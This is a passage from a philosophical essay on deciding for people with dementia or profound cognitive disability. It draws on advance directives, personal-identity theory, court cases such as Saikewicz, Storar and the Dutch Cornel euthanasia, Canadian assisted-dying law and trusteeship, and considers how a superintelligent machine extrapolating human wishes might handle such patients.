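This protects many people in the earlier and middle stages of dementia whose present values differ from their former ones. Whether it protects Clara depends on details of her behaviour. If she pulls up weeds because she likes the feel of the soil, that shows only a desire. If she is ashamed when a visitor sees the flower bed untidy, she may still value something, and Dworkin would have less reason to say that only the headmistress can decide. If pleasure is all she has left, Jaworska's argument no longer covers her, though Dresser's still does.

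In late-stage dementia, a patient may express herself only by opening her mouth for a spoon. Terman, Steinberg and Hinerman (2022), in *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia*, examine documents that tell carers to stop spoon-feeding. They list 24 common flaws and find that none of the documents they criticise deals effectively with a patient who appears to want to keep eating. They rightly note that opening the mouth and swallowing can be a reflex, and so may not express a wish to eat. But they also advise people to make their directives irrevocable, which would bind even a patient who really did want to eat.

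### Whether one person can bind another

Dworkin assumes that Clara at seventy and Clara at eighty are the same person. In "Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem" (1988), the philosopher Allen Buchanan examines an argument that they may not be. The argument assumes that a directive has authority only over the person who wrote it. On a theory like Derek Parfit's, a person survives only as long as enough psychological connections hold, such as memories, intentions and character traits. Severe dementia destroys most of these. The earlier Clara's directive would then have no more authority over the later Clara than over anyone else.

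Whether someone with dementia remains the same person depends partly on how we count the connections. Parfit distinguished direct connections between two times from an overlapping chain of strong connections, each linking one day to the next. Suppose Clara loses 0.1 per cent of her remaining connections every day. Every link in the chain is strong, but after ten years she has 0.999 to the power of 3,650, or about 2.6 per cent, of the connections she started with. She is still the same person if the chain is enough, at least until so little remains that even one day's connections are few, but not if identity requires strong direct connections across the ten years. Wijsbek and Nys require direct connections and conclude that someone with severe dementia is no longer the person who wrote the directive.

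Buchanan replies that we can choose how much continuity to require, and have good reason to require little, since contracts, debts and marriages would otherwise lapse whenever people changed a great deal. With a low threshold, a patient will almost always remain the same person until the damage is so severe that no person is left, and then there is no second person whom following the directive could wrong. The first person's interests can still bind others, as a will does after a death. This last step is uncomfortable, because a patient who no longer counts as a person may still enjoy her life. Ben may not count as a person in this demanding sense either, and nobody would conclude that another person's directive could settle whether he gets antibiotics.

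Wijsbek and Nys prefer a biological account of identity. Human beings begin as something less than persons, and some stop being persons before they die, but each remains the same human being throughout. Otherwise a new human being would come into existence whenever dementia became severe enough. On this account, the woman in the garden is the individual Clara was thinking of when she signed the document. The document is therefore about the right individual, but that doesn't establish its authority over her. A woman of forty isn't bound by the vow she made at twelve never to marry, even though she is the same human being who made it.

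For "Neurodegeneration and Identity" (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often alters character and moral behaviour early on, Alzheimer's mainly affects memory at first, and ALS chiefly impairs movement. The relatives reported the patient's symptoms and judged how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity the most. Moral changes, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, best explained these judgements, while memory loss had no measurable effect. When the patient seemed like a different person, the relationship had usually suffered too.

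This finding is awkward for any theory that bases identity mainly on memory. If Clara has forgotten her school but is still kind and fair, her daughter will probably say that she is still Clara. If Clara had frontotemporal dementia and had turned callous, her daughter might say that her mother was gone. But the survey measured how patients seem to others, and a wife who says that her husband is "not the man I married" still identifies herself as his wife. The relatives also had to rely on their memories of what the patient was like years before.

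Toomey (2021), in *How to End Our Stories*, surveyed 235 seniors across the United States online and interviewed 25 more in retirement communities in Brookline, Massachusetts. He asked when they would want the law to let someone else make decisions for them. Toomey reports a near-consensus that the law should step in only once their future self no longer continued the story of their lives, rather than when their brains worked too badly or they acted against their core values. In the survey, 63 per cent wanted whoever then decided for them to choose as they would have chosen, 33 per cent wanted an independent judgement of their best interests, and 4 per cent would let the decision-maker's own interests count.

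The 63 per cent could support Dworkin's view. But Toomey calls his participants a diverse but limited group, and they were people looking ahead to dementia, so he asked only the earlier selves. Their answer is also puzzling, because if people with dementia should lose the right to decide on the grounds that they are no longer the same people, it isn't obvious why their earlier selves should decide for them. The third who preferred an independent judgement avoid this difficulty.

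### Thinking with other people's help

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska mostly look for the patient's wishes inside the patient. In *Socially and temporally extended end-of-life decision-making process for dementia patients* (2011), Muramoto argues that as dementia advances, the people around a patient become part of her mind. The argument draws on work in cognitive science and philosophy that treats outside aids as parts of thinking. In an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's, writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories.

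Clara's daughter may do something similar for her. She finishes her mother's sentences, reminds her that she hates lilies and puts on the hymns they used to sing at school. A scan of Clara's brain would not show any of this. Muramoto proposes that the patient, her family and her doctor make decisions together over the years of the illness, so that no one has to choose at a single moment between a competent former self and an incompetent present one.

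This describes good care well, and a machine could learn from it which of Clara's preferences appear only in familiar company. But Clara's helpers, unlike Otto's notebook, have wishes of their own. Her daughter may be exhausted, or afraid of losing her mother, and this can influence the shared decisions without anyone intending it. The daughter also knew Clara as a headmistress, while a nurse who came last year knows her only as the woman in the garden, so two groups of helpers could sustain rather different values in her.

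### A death in the Netherlands

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a seventy-four-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel's mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel made a written request to be given euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still "passably conscious". In 2015 she revised the request to say that she wanted euthanasia when she thought the time was right. Her family doctor considered her competent on both occasions.

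Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She had worked with small children all her life, and she handed out tasks to the other residents and became distraught when they disobeyed. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her on three occasions whether to help her die, she never said yes, and once answered that this would be going too far.

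Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month, then consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family. All agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her condition met the terms of the directive. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the coma-inducing drug, and her son-in-law laid her back down.

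Prosecutors charged Arends under the euthanasia law and, alternatively, with murder. A district court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. It held that a directive written by a competent person takes the place of a present request, and that a doctor need not ask an incompetent patient to confirm it. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in April 2020.

The ruling gives precedent autonomy legal force, but Mrs Cornel, unlike Margo, was miserable most of the time. Her experiential interests therefore did not clearly weigh against the directive, and a doctor who wished only to end her suffering might have reached the same decision. Wijsbek and Nys say doctors still face a painful dilemma when a patient with a directive seems content. They agree with the court that it made no sense to ask Mrs Cornel for confirmation, but admit that killing a conscious person who doesn't know it is about to happen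 "smacks of murder".

Her wording also shows how hard it is for an earlier self to give exact instructions. Read literally, the 2015 version left the timing to a judgement she could no longer make. Wijsbek and Nys explain that Dutch medical guidance at the time still required patients to confirm their wish. In the nursing home, she still had something in common with her earlier self. She tried to keep order among her "children", and when staff caught her after she had soiled another resident's floor, she hurried away ashamed. Jaworska might see remnants of her values in this, though old habits could produce much the same behaviour.

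### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed people to request medical assistance in dying (MAID) in advance since 30 October 2024. They must have a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity, and their requests go on a provincial register. The Gouvernement du Québec counted 1,752 requests by 31 October 2025. The health ministry's latest figure, reported in CityNews' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026), is 3,463 as of 4 October 2026. People registered about five requests a day in both periods.

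Nobody has yet published how many of these requests have ended in an assisted death. The ministry expects the number to appear in a forthcoming report by the province's end-of-life care commission, the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie. The synopsis of the commission's *Rapport annuel d’activités 2024-2025* gives 6,268 assisted deaths for the year to March 2025, or 7.9 per cent of all deaths, but doesn't separate out any that followed an advance request. The available figures therefore show that thousands of people want this power over their later selves, but almost nothing about how doctors respond to such a request when the patient seems happy.

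Canada's criminal code still prohibits such deaths. AQDMD's *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), a statement by a Quebec group that campaigns for assisted dying, reports that some professionals held back for fear of prosecution, despite guidance from the province's prosecutors. In October 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-41 to remove the prohibition. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), the change would apply only in provinces and territories that pass their own safeguards. Alberta has already barred advance requests.

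According to BLG's *Bill C-41* (2026), a law firm's summary, a person making a request would already need a diagnosis and would have to describe the "observable clinical manifestations" that she expects to cause her lasting and intolerable suffering. Two independent assessors would later decide whether she had reached that condition and was suffering intolerably. If they were unsure whether her consent still held, they would have to wait 30 days.

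Justice Minister Sean Fraser has also said that patients who are still content with their lives would not receive an assisted death, even if they met the conditions they had written down, according to Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*. The bill would thus require both a request from the earlier self and suffering in the present self, so someone like Margo would not qualify. On Dworkin's theory, this requirement fails to respect Margo's autonomy, while Dresser's concerns would support it. The requirement resembles Yudkowsky's early idea that a distant wish should have more power to prevent something than to bring it about.

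Samir Sinha, a Toronto geriatrician whom CityNews interviewed, is comfortable with an assisted death when the patient is clearly miserable in the way she foresaw, but gets nervous when her quality of life is harder to judge. Krista Carr, who heads the disability charity Inclusion Canada, objects to the whole scheme in *Canada introduces bill to allow people to be euthanised* (2026), because she regards a person's consent to her own death as that person's most basic protection. Supporters reply that requiring consent at the time of death also shortens lives. CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026) explains that people under such a rule may choose to die earlier than they would like, while they can still consent. Terman and colleagues make the same point about people who don't trust others to follow their directives. A woman in Clara's position might have died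 at seventy-two to avoid being bound to live at eighty, and so missed her time in the garden.

Bill C-41 covers assisted death, whereas Clara's document refuses a treatment, so the bill wouldn't settle what to do about her pneumonia. But lawmakers and superintelligent machines both have to decide how much the earlier Clara's values should count in a decision about the present one.

### What "knew more" gives back

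Suppose a machine scans Clara's brain at eighty and extrapolates from the mind it finds. Under Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more", the machine can correct her ignorance, and she is ignorant of nearly everything about her own life. The phrase could cover three very different operations. The machine might tell her that she has pneumonia. It might also tell her that she ran a school and once signed a document. Or it might restore her memories, including those of running the school, and with them the concerns that led her to sign.

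| What the machine adds to its model of Clara | Who probably results | What she may say about antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the pneumonia and the cure | The woman in the garden, slightly better informed | Yes |
| The facts of her past, as if from a biography | Someone who knows about the headmistress but doesn't feel like her | Yes, perhaps with some respect for the document |
| Her lost memories and old concerns | The headmistress, who now also knows the garden | No, unless the garden has changed her mind |
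| Adult knowledge and reasoning, without her memories or concerns | A capable woman with no past | Nobody can tell |

Clara the headmistress wouldn't recognise the values of the woman in the last row, and Clara in the garden wouldn't understand them. The machine would have to choose what sort of adult to make of Clara, just as it would with Ana. The third row avoids that choice by using a life Clara actually led, but it brings back the earlier self through the present self's brain.

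One can test how much the present Clara contributes by running the procedure on a variant of her who is frightened of the garden and hates the nurses, and restoring the same memories and concerns. If both versions end up refusing the antibiotics with equal conviction, her mind at eighty has made no difference to the answer, and reading the document would have given the same answer without a scan.

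If the machine restores only part of Clara's earlier values, the answer depends on how much it restores. Suppose her present enjoyment counts 6 points in favour of living on, and her old horror of dependence, at full strength, counts 10 points against. If the machine restores half of the horror, she wants the antibiotics by 6 points to 5. If it restores 70 per cent, she refuses them by 7 to 6. The answer changes at 60 per cent, and nothing in her present brain determines how much the machine should restore.

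A defender of full restoration can say that Clara never gave up these concerns but lost them to a disease, so returning them is more like finding Fred's lost glasses than giving him new opinions. This is persuasive for memories, which are largely information about what happened to her, but less so for the horror. Someone who grows out of a fear has no duty to get it back, and the woman in the garden may be better off without hers even if she didn't lose it by reflection. Yudkowsky's formula would normally settle this by appeal to what sort of person Clara wishes to be. The headmistress had a firm answer, but the woman in the garden may have none, unless she still values things in Jaworska's sense. Using the headmistress's answer would therefore assume that the earlier self should prevail, which is the point in dispute.

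Railton's ideal adviser doesn't avoid this problem either. Clara-Plus would know both lives completely, and would consider what she would want if she were back in the garden. But she would still have to decide whether her old convictions were among the interests of the woman in the garden. Den Hartogh says they are, and Dresser would object that the woman no longer cares about them.

### If the disease could be reversed

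A superintelligence might be able to cure dementia, which would make it much easier to decide whether to treat Clara's pneumonia. When she signed the document, she was choosing between an earlier death and more years with the disease. She wasn't considering that doctors might treat the infection, reverse the dementia and let her run her own life again. The headmistress would very likely have preferred that to both alternatives, and the woman in the garden would live too. Even a good prospect of a cure in two years would be a strong reason to give the antibiotics, because a mistaken death can't be undone and a cured Clara could say what she wanted.

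It would remain unclear who may impose the cure. Clara is content and may push the needle away, and an individual dynamic might never produce a request for the cure on her behalf. The restored Clara would probably be grateful, though the treatment would have caused part of her gratitude. Her approval would still be better evidence than the approval of a woman trained by a machine to love a quiet room, because Clara formed the restored values herself over a lifetime, before anyone thought of curing her. It would also be better evidence than Ben's approval of a cure, because he has no earlier values to recover.

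The present Clara might also lose something. If the cure erased her years in the garden, a defender of the present self could say it had ended one life to resume another. A gradual cure that restored the old memories and kept the recent ones would avoid most of this objection, because the woman who woke each morning would be strongly connected to the woman of the day before. She could then decide for herself what she thought of the garden.

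An incomplete cure would be harder to judge. If the disease had destroyed the physical traces of Clara's memories, the machine could restore her ability to reason but would have to rebuild her memories from school records, photographs and her daughter's stories. Strohminger and Nichols's results suggest that her family would accept her as Clara if she had her old moral character, whatever she had forgotten. But their acceptance wouldn't be independent evidence that she was Clara, because the machine would have built that character partly from what they told it.

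## Trustees and best interests in place of extrapolation

Clara's family can look for what she used to believe, but Ben has no earlier views to consult. Many lawyers and philosophers conclude that there is nothing to extrapolate for someone like him, and that other people must judge what is good for him and be accountable for that judgement. Some American courts tried extrapolation decades before anyone proposed it for machines.

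### Joseph Saikewicz's chemotherapy

In April 1976 doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man in a Massachusetts state institution, had acute leukaemia. He had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a mental age of about two years and eight months, communicated by gestures and grunts, and couldn't tell anyone whether he was in pain. His two sisters, the only relatives anyone could find, preferred not to get involved. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably for two to thirteen months. It would also make him very ill, and staff might have to restrain him during the infusions. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain.

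A local judge ordered doctors not to give the chemotherapy, and the state's highest court upheld the order that July. Saikewicz died in September, without pain. The court published its reasons the following year, in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Competent people may refuse a treatment that only postpones death and adds to their suffering, and the judges thought that denying Saikewicz this option would treat him as a lesser person. Since he couldn't choose, they asked what he would choose if he were competent, "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual".

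Most people with Saikewicz's type of leukaemia choose chemotherapy. The judges thought this was little evidence of what Saikewicz would have chosen, because other patients know why they are in pain, and hope makes the pain easier to bear. A fair comparison would be with people who were told only that something unfamiliar was going to hurt them, in a strange place and perhaps under restraint, for benefits they could not understand, and nobody knows how many of them would agree to it.

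The test has the same structure as Railton's ideal adviser. The judges imagine an improved Saikewicz, who can understand leukaemia and weigh risks, and consider what he would want for the actual Saikewicz, who can't. In Yudkowsky's terms, competence is an upgrade to the mind, and the clause about incompetency requires the judges to take into account that the actual patient hasn't received it. Without the clause, they would consider what the improved man would want for himself. He would understand the treatment and might well choose it, as most people do.

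However, very little in the answer came from Saikewicz himself. The judges knew that he would be frightened and would not cooperate, but they had no evidence of how much fear he would accept for another month of life. On the figures before them, chemotherapy offered an average of 0.6 months of remission (30 per cent of two months) to 5.2 months (40 per cent of thirteen). Whether a man would accept weeks of terror for five months might depend on how much he loved being alive. The guardian appointed by the local judge for the case recommended against treatment on much the same facts, but he described this as in Saikewicz's "best interests". Asking what Saikewicz would have chosen showed respect for him, but it seems to have added little else.

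Substituted judgement can also make other people's decisions look like the patient's own. The doctrine began in 1816, when an English court allowed a gift from the estate of a man who could not manage his affairs to someone he had no duty to support. In 1969 a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from an incompetent man for his brother, presuming he would have agreed because both would benefit. Massachusetts later applied the doctrine to sterilisation and antipsychotic drugs. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a judge there may not authorise such treatment merely because it would be good for the patient. Another Massachusetts case, *Matter of McKnight*, describes a 1987 settlement under which a judge could use substituted judgement to authorise "aversive procedures", unpleasant stimuli meant to discourage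 certain behaviour, on clients of a private institution. A judge who approved one would be finding that the client would have chosen it if competent.

### John Storar's transfusions

In 1980, John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months and was dying of bladder cancer. He had lived in a New York state facility since he was five, and his mother visited him almost every day. He was losing blood, and transfusions every week or two gave him the energy to feed himself, walk and run. But he disliked the transfusions, and staff had to sedate him beforehand. His mother asked the doctors to stop them because she wanted him to be comfortable and believed he would want the same.

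The lower courts agreed with her. One of them, in *In re Storar*, cited the Saikewicz decision and held that Storar had the same right as anyone else to refuse treatment, and that his mother could exercise it for him. The transfusions continued during the appeals, and he died before the New York Court of Appeals issued *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), which reversed the decision. The majority called it unrealistic to try to determine what Storar would want if he were competent, and quoted an expert witness who had compared this to asking whether "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

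The majority decided to treat Storar as the law treats an infant. A parent may choose among reasonable treatments for a child but may not refuse one that will save the child's life. The judges compared Storar's transfusions to food, which would not cure his cancer either but would keep him from dying of something else first. They were willing to follow a patient's wish if there was evidence of one, so the same judgment let doctors disconnect an elderly member of a Catholic religious order from a respirator. He had said clearly, while competent, that he would not want one if his condition were hopeless.

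The judges gave up extrapolation but still disagreed about what was good for Storar. The majority said he could run about after a transfusion. Judge Jones, who dissented, pointed to the trial court's findings that staff had recently had to tie down Storar's arm to stop him pulling out the needle, that he left his room less than before, and that the transfusions did not make him more comfortable. He would have let the mother's refusal stand. Saikewicz faced weeks of severe illness for a modest chance of remission, while Storar could go on with much of his ordinary life. A judge might therefore refuse the chemotherapy and allow the transfusions under either standard, so the two outcomes don't prove that the standards lead to different results.

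Philosophers still disagree about whether the question the New York judges dismissed has an answer. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that substituted judgement makes no sense for someone who has never formed relevant preferences. *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account* objects that they have shown only that nobody can know what such a person would have wanted. The paper mainly concerns patients who will gain or regain the ability to decide, such as newborns. It argues that if a temporarily unconscious adult has interests, the most plausible explanation of those interests also allows others to reconstruct a choice for someone who has never been conscious.

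The question of what Ben would think about blood transfusions if he were competent may make sense and still have no answer. If someone had tossed a coin this morning, it would have landed heads or tails, but it doesn't follow that there is a fact about which. Similarly, a competent Ben would have had some opinion, but which one would depend on how he became competent, so better evidence about him wouldn't help a judge.

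### What a best-interests decision takes into account

Under the best-interests standard, a decision-maker looks for the option that is best for the person. One influential version relies on generic interests that any reasonable person would have in the circumstances, such as freedom from pain and the restoration or development of physical and mental abilities. English law pays much more attention to the individual. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales and mostly applies to people aged 16 and over, has a checklist in section 4 for anyone deciding for someone who lacks capacity.

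The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances and may not rely merely on the person's age, appearance or condition. They must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, involve the person as far as possible, and consult the person's carers and others with an interest in the person's welfare. If the treatment would keep the person alive, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if the person had capacity, and anything else the person would be likely to consider.

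The checklist items about what the person would consider bring in some substituted judgement. *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account* traces this mixture partly to cases about money, and quotes a consultation paper proposing that decision-makers first attempt a substituted judgement and then apply a modified best-interests test. Most of the checklist is useful for Clara, but there is almost nothing to enter for Ben under beliefs and values, which leaves his present feelings, his prospects and what his carers have noticed. The Act gives none of these a fixed weight, so two conscientious people can work through the whole list and still disagree, as the New York judges did.

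Who decides therefore matters a great deal. Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that the Saikewicz ruling took such decisions away from families and doctors and gave them to courts, and that the delay would prolong many patients' suffering. The Massachusetts judges kept to their position in *In the Matter of Spring*, which concerned a man with dementia who was on dialysis. His wife and son thought he would want to stop it, and the local judge found that he would. The higher court still held that the judge should not have left the final decision to the family and the man's doctor.

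A court can apply this standard without a complete theory of what is good for people, because judges share most of their ideas about it with the people they serve. A superintelligence would need someone to supply those ideas. CEV was meant to spare programmers that task, and Yudkowsky would probably object to a list of interests for Ben as he did to a list of rights. One response is to let humanity's combined volition determine what is good for people who can't judge for themselves. Everyone would then be Ben's trustee, and any errors in the result would be mistakes about him that most people share.

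### The UN convention and the needle

Many disability advocates think the best-interests standard still gives other people too much power. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), which explains the article, the committee that monitors the convention says countries should replace substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, those around them should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Unlike the convention, the comment doesn't bind governments. Canada and Australia also declared, when they joined the convention, that they understood it to allow substitute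 decision-making in some circumstances.

Storar's case shows how the two standards differ. His best interests probably included the weeks of walking and running that the transfusions gave him. If his carers tried to interpret his will, they would have to give more weight to his pulling at the needle. But he also wanted to run about, and he didn't know that the needle made this possible. He resembled Fred choosing between the two boxes. An interpreter who concluded that Storar "really" wanted the blood would be correcting one of his beliefs and predicting what he would then want.

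That is a very small extrapolation, and it seems legitimate, since Storar himself had both desires. But it doesn't settle the matter, because he might have hated the needle more than he enjoyed running, and the only evidence was his behaviour in a situation he didn't understand. The committee's standard gives carers a good reason to look harder at that behaviour before they appeal to what a reasonable person would want. It helps them much less when the decision concerns something the person has no feelings about, such as whether to invest his savings.

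### A trustee as a prosthesis

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis propose that a trustee help the person think. In a 2009 article, they compare the trustee to an artificial leg, which does some of the work of a missing leg without replacing the person who walks. A trustee's reasoning could similarly do part or even all of a person's thinking. The trustee's aim is to assemble an individual idea of the good from the person's own responses. Silvers and Francis require that the person be the sole inspiration for this idea and that every component of it be personal to them.

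For Ben, this would mean years of careful observation. A trustee might notice that he relaxes to slow choral music but not to the same tune on a piano, and that a stranger upsets him less if his usual carer is humming. The trustee could use hundreds of such details to describe a good life for Ben that would suit hardly anyone else. A machine that could keep up such close observation might do this far better than a tired nurse.

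In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan doubt that the result would be Ben's own idea. They point out that the tailor, not the customer, makes a suit, even if it fits closely and the customer shows clearly where it pinches. Wasserman and McMahan think a person must assess the trustee's proposals or suggest changes to count as an author, and that someone who lacks self-consciousness and practical reasoning can't do this. They find the problem less serious for someone like Clara, who once had views that a surrogate can act on.

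This objection seems right about authorship, but Ben may not need to be an author. A description tailored to him is much better than a generic one if it leads the people around him to treat him better. But calling the trustee a prosthesis risks hiding how much power the trustee has. Unlike an artificial leg, a carer who spends years interpreting Ben will have opinions about almost everything he does. Ben is safer if other people can see which parts of the description came from him and can challenge the rest.

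Nobody should assume too quickly that Ben can't contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports a dispute over whether any human beings are as limited as these arguments suppose. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to think that any are, while McMahan thinks some very probably are, since brain development can stop at any stage. Even if McMahan is right, it is extremely hard to tell whether a particular person is that limited, because tests can miss unusual and nonverbal kinds of understanding. A trustee who keeps offering Ben choices may find that he can do more than anyone thought.

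### Votes and jury seats

In another 2009 article, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extends the use of surrogates to politics. She argues that equal respect requires giving citizens with cognitive disabilities an equal right to vote and serve on juries. If someone's impairment is too severe for her to form a view about candidates, her guardian should vote on her behalf and in her interests, much as guardians already manage property and sign contracts. Otherwise, Nussbaum says, a large group of citizens "do not count".

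Wasserman and McMahan reply that her argument would also cover infants and animals. Wolves have interests that a surrogate could protect, for instance by voting against a politician who supports shooting them from helicopters. An appeal to human dignity doesn't exclude wolves unless someone explains what that dignity consists of. Everyone agrees that children have it, yet no country gives them surrogate voters, and few people think this insults them. A twelve-year-old seems to have a stronger claim than an adult with a radical impairment, because she understands more and would learn from taking part.

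Wasserman and McMahan reject the possible answer that children will vote later, because nobody would accept a law that made thirty-year-olds wait until they were fifty. Another possible answer is that parents already vote with their children in mind. If they can be relied on to do that, they can also represent a disabled son, who would need a formal surrogate only after they died or could no longer represent him.

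Someone could also accept the conclusion that everyone with interests should have some influence. Yudkowsky already includes infants in the extrapolation base, and Moret includes animals, so neither would find this absurd. The comparison with wolves and babies works against Nussbaum because she bases the surrogate's vote on equal citizenship, which she doesn't offer to wolves.

Wasserman and McMahan's other objection is harder to accept in this way. They argue that a surrogate's vote isn't the represented person's vote, because voting means making a decision, and she has made none. A guardian can't even exercise her right to vote foolishly, since he has a duty to protect her interests. Surrogate jury service is even stranger, because jurors swear to set their interests aside, which leaves the surrogate with no interests of hers to represent. If she dislikes loud voices, he would be wrong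 to distrust a loud witness on her behalf. Nussbaum concedes that the surrogate would use his own judgement and that there would be no point in bringing her along, but she values having the woman's name in the jury pool, which Wasserman and McMahan call a charade.

Nussbaum asks how anyone can exclude such people while allowing votes from citizens who know nothing about the candidates. But an ignorant citizen who votes badly is still voting, which a person who can't form any political judgement isn't doing. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey more candidly conclude that people who can't assess their own interests should lose the vote, and that trustees should represent those interests so that politicians don't ignore them.

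The same candour would improve CEV. A trustee who votes on Ben's behalf is reporting what would be good for him, so a machine that counted the vote among humanity's extrapolated wishes would be recording a wish that nobody had. The machine could instead record separately the interests of people who have no considered wishes. Designers would then have to defend openly the weight they gave those interests, because they could no longer present it as a count of what people want.

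### The girl called Ashley

Every version of trusteeship depends on trustees who can tell the person's good from their own. The best-known test of this is the case of a girl known publicly only as Ashley. She was born in 1997 with a brain condition that left her unable to walk, talk or sit up, and her doctors expected her mind to stay at the level of a baby a few months old. In 2004, when she was six, surgeons at Seattle Children's Hospital removed her uterus and breast buds at her parents' request and with the approval of the hospital's ethics committee. Doctors then gave her high doses of oestrogen for more than two years, which closed the growth plates in her bones and kept her small.

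Her parents defended the treatment on a website in 2007, saying they had chosen it for her comfort and not for their own convenience. She would be easier to lift if she stayed small, so her family could go on holding her, turning her over and taking her out, and she would spend less time in bed. Without a uterus she would never have period pains, and without breasts she would be more comfortable lying down and in her wheelchair straps.

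Disability groups were appalled. Many argued that the doctors had altered a child's body to solve a problem that hoists, paid carers and a suitable house could have solved, and feared that other parents would ask for the same treatment. The state's disability protection agency investigated and concluded that the hospital had broken the law by removing her uterus without a court order, which the hospital accepted. Kittay, whose grown daughter has severe cognitive impairments, also rejects the idea that an adult body is inappropriate for such a person.

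Ashley's parents did benefit from having a lighter daughter, but this doesn't show that they were wrong. Ana and her parents both benefit when she sleeps through the night. A fairer test is to ask which of the trustees' reasons would remain if they had all the help they could want. With hoists and carers, much of the case for keeping Ashley small would disappear, although her parents could still say that she prefers their arms to a machine. If she does, that reason is based on her own preference, but it is a separate question whether it is strong enough to justify irreversible treatment, especially as better equipment might become available later.

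Ashley's parents also wrote that a child's body suited her mind better and gave her more dignity. This reason would remain however much help they had. It comes from an ideal about how bodies and minds should match, not from Ashley, who has no concept of dignity. Some of her defenders hold an opposite ideal, that every girl should grow into a woman, and Ashley has no opinion about that either. Checking for self-interest doesn't reveal either ideal, because the people who hold them have nothing to gain.

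Mistaken convictions are easier to deal with when they are about what a treatment does. In *Custody of a Minor* (1978), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reviewed an order requiring parents to let their child have chemotherapy for leukaemia. The following year, in *Custody of a Minor (No. 3)*, it considered a further order that the parents stop giving the three-year-old laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, along with large doses of vitamins and enzyme enemas. Evidence can show that parents who believe in laetrile are wrong about its effects, but no experiment could show that Ashley's parents were wrong about dignity.

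A superintelligence would not get injured or tired, and it could probably care for Ashley well whatever her size. It might therefore be free of the conflict of interest that worried her parents' critics. But it would have learned what dignity means from the people who built and trained it. If they shared her parents' ideal, it could apply that ideal to every child like Ashley, with much less public argument than her single operation in Seattle caused.

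### Ana, Ben and Clara in a trustee's care

A machine that followed this approach would let Ana's parents choose between the farm and the city, as long as both were reasonable places to grow up. It would intervene if they refused her life-saving treatment, because any trustee can see that she needs it. It would also reject the upbringing that trained her to love a quiet room, because her abilities and friendships matter to her life. It could do so without the approval of any woman she might become. But its designers would have to decide how much her friendships matter compared with her contentment.

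If Clara's refusal of antibiotics met the legal conditions for a binding advance decision, English doctors would have to follow it. Otherwise, a trustee would weigh as evidence both the convictions she held as a headmistress and her present enjoyment of the garden. Her daughter could give evidence about what Clara had meant by the document but, as in Mr Spring's case, wouldn't make the final decision. The UN committee's standard is less helpful here than it sounds, since Clara's earlier will and her present preferences are both her own but conflict.

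Ben would gain the most. The machine would learn what soothes him and keep strangers at a distance, and it would not have to imagine a competent Ben to find out whether he likes a record. If he developed leukaemia, it would consider the same facts as the Massachusetts judges, and it might find a way to give the drugs without frightening him. A treatment that gave him language would be much harder to judge. A trustee guided by his present pleasures would see little reason to risk them, while one who counted mental development among every person's interests would probably go ahead, and nothing Ben does or feels can show which trustee is right.

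## Is there a standard personhood they are meant to reach?

A trustee who would risk Ben's present pleasures to give him language probably believes that human beings are meant to speak and reason. Yudkowsky relies on a similar belief when he objects to turning babies into super-infants, though he says the idea that they are destined to become human comes from their genes and parents.

Ana's genes make it very likely that she will learn to talk and reason if she grows up in an ordinary home, but that doesn't mean she is meant to. They also make it likely that her hearing will fade when she is old, and nobody thinks a doctor who saved her hearing would be keeping her from becoming what she was meant to be. Her parents do have an idea of what she should become, but parents are sometimes wrong about that. If Ben's genes caused his impairment and his parents spent years hoping he would talk, then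 what his genes made likely conflicts with what his parents wanted.

Philosophers have looked for a better basis for the belief, usually while trying to explain why impaired human beings matter more than animals with similar minds, or why their condition is a misfortune. Those explanations are not enough to decide whether a machine that could change Ben should do so, because he might matter as much as anyone and still have no need to become a man who can talk.

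### Flourishing as a human being

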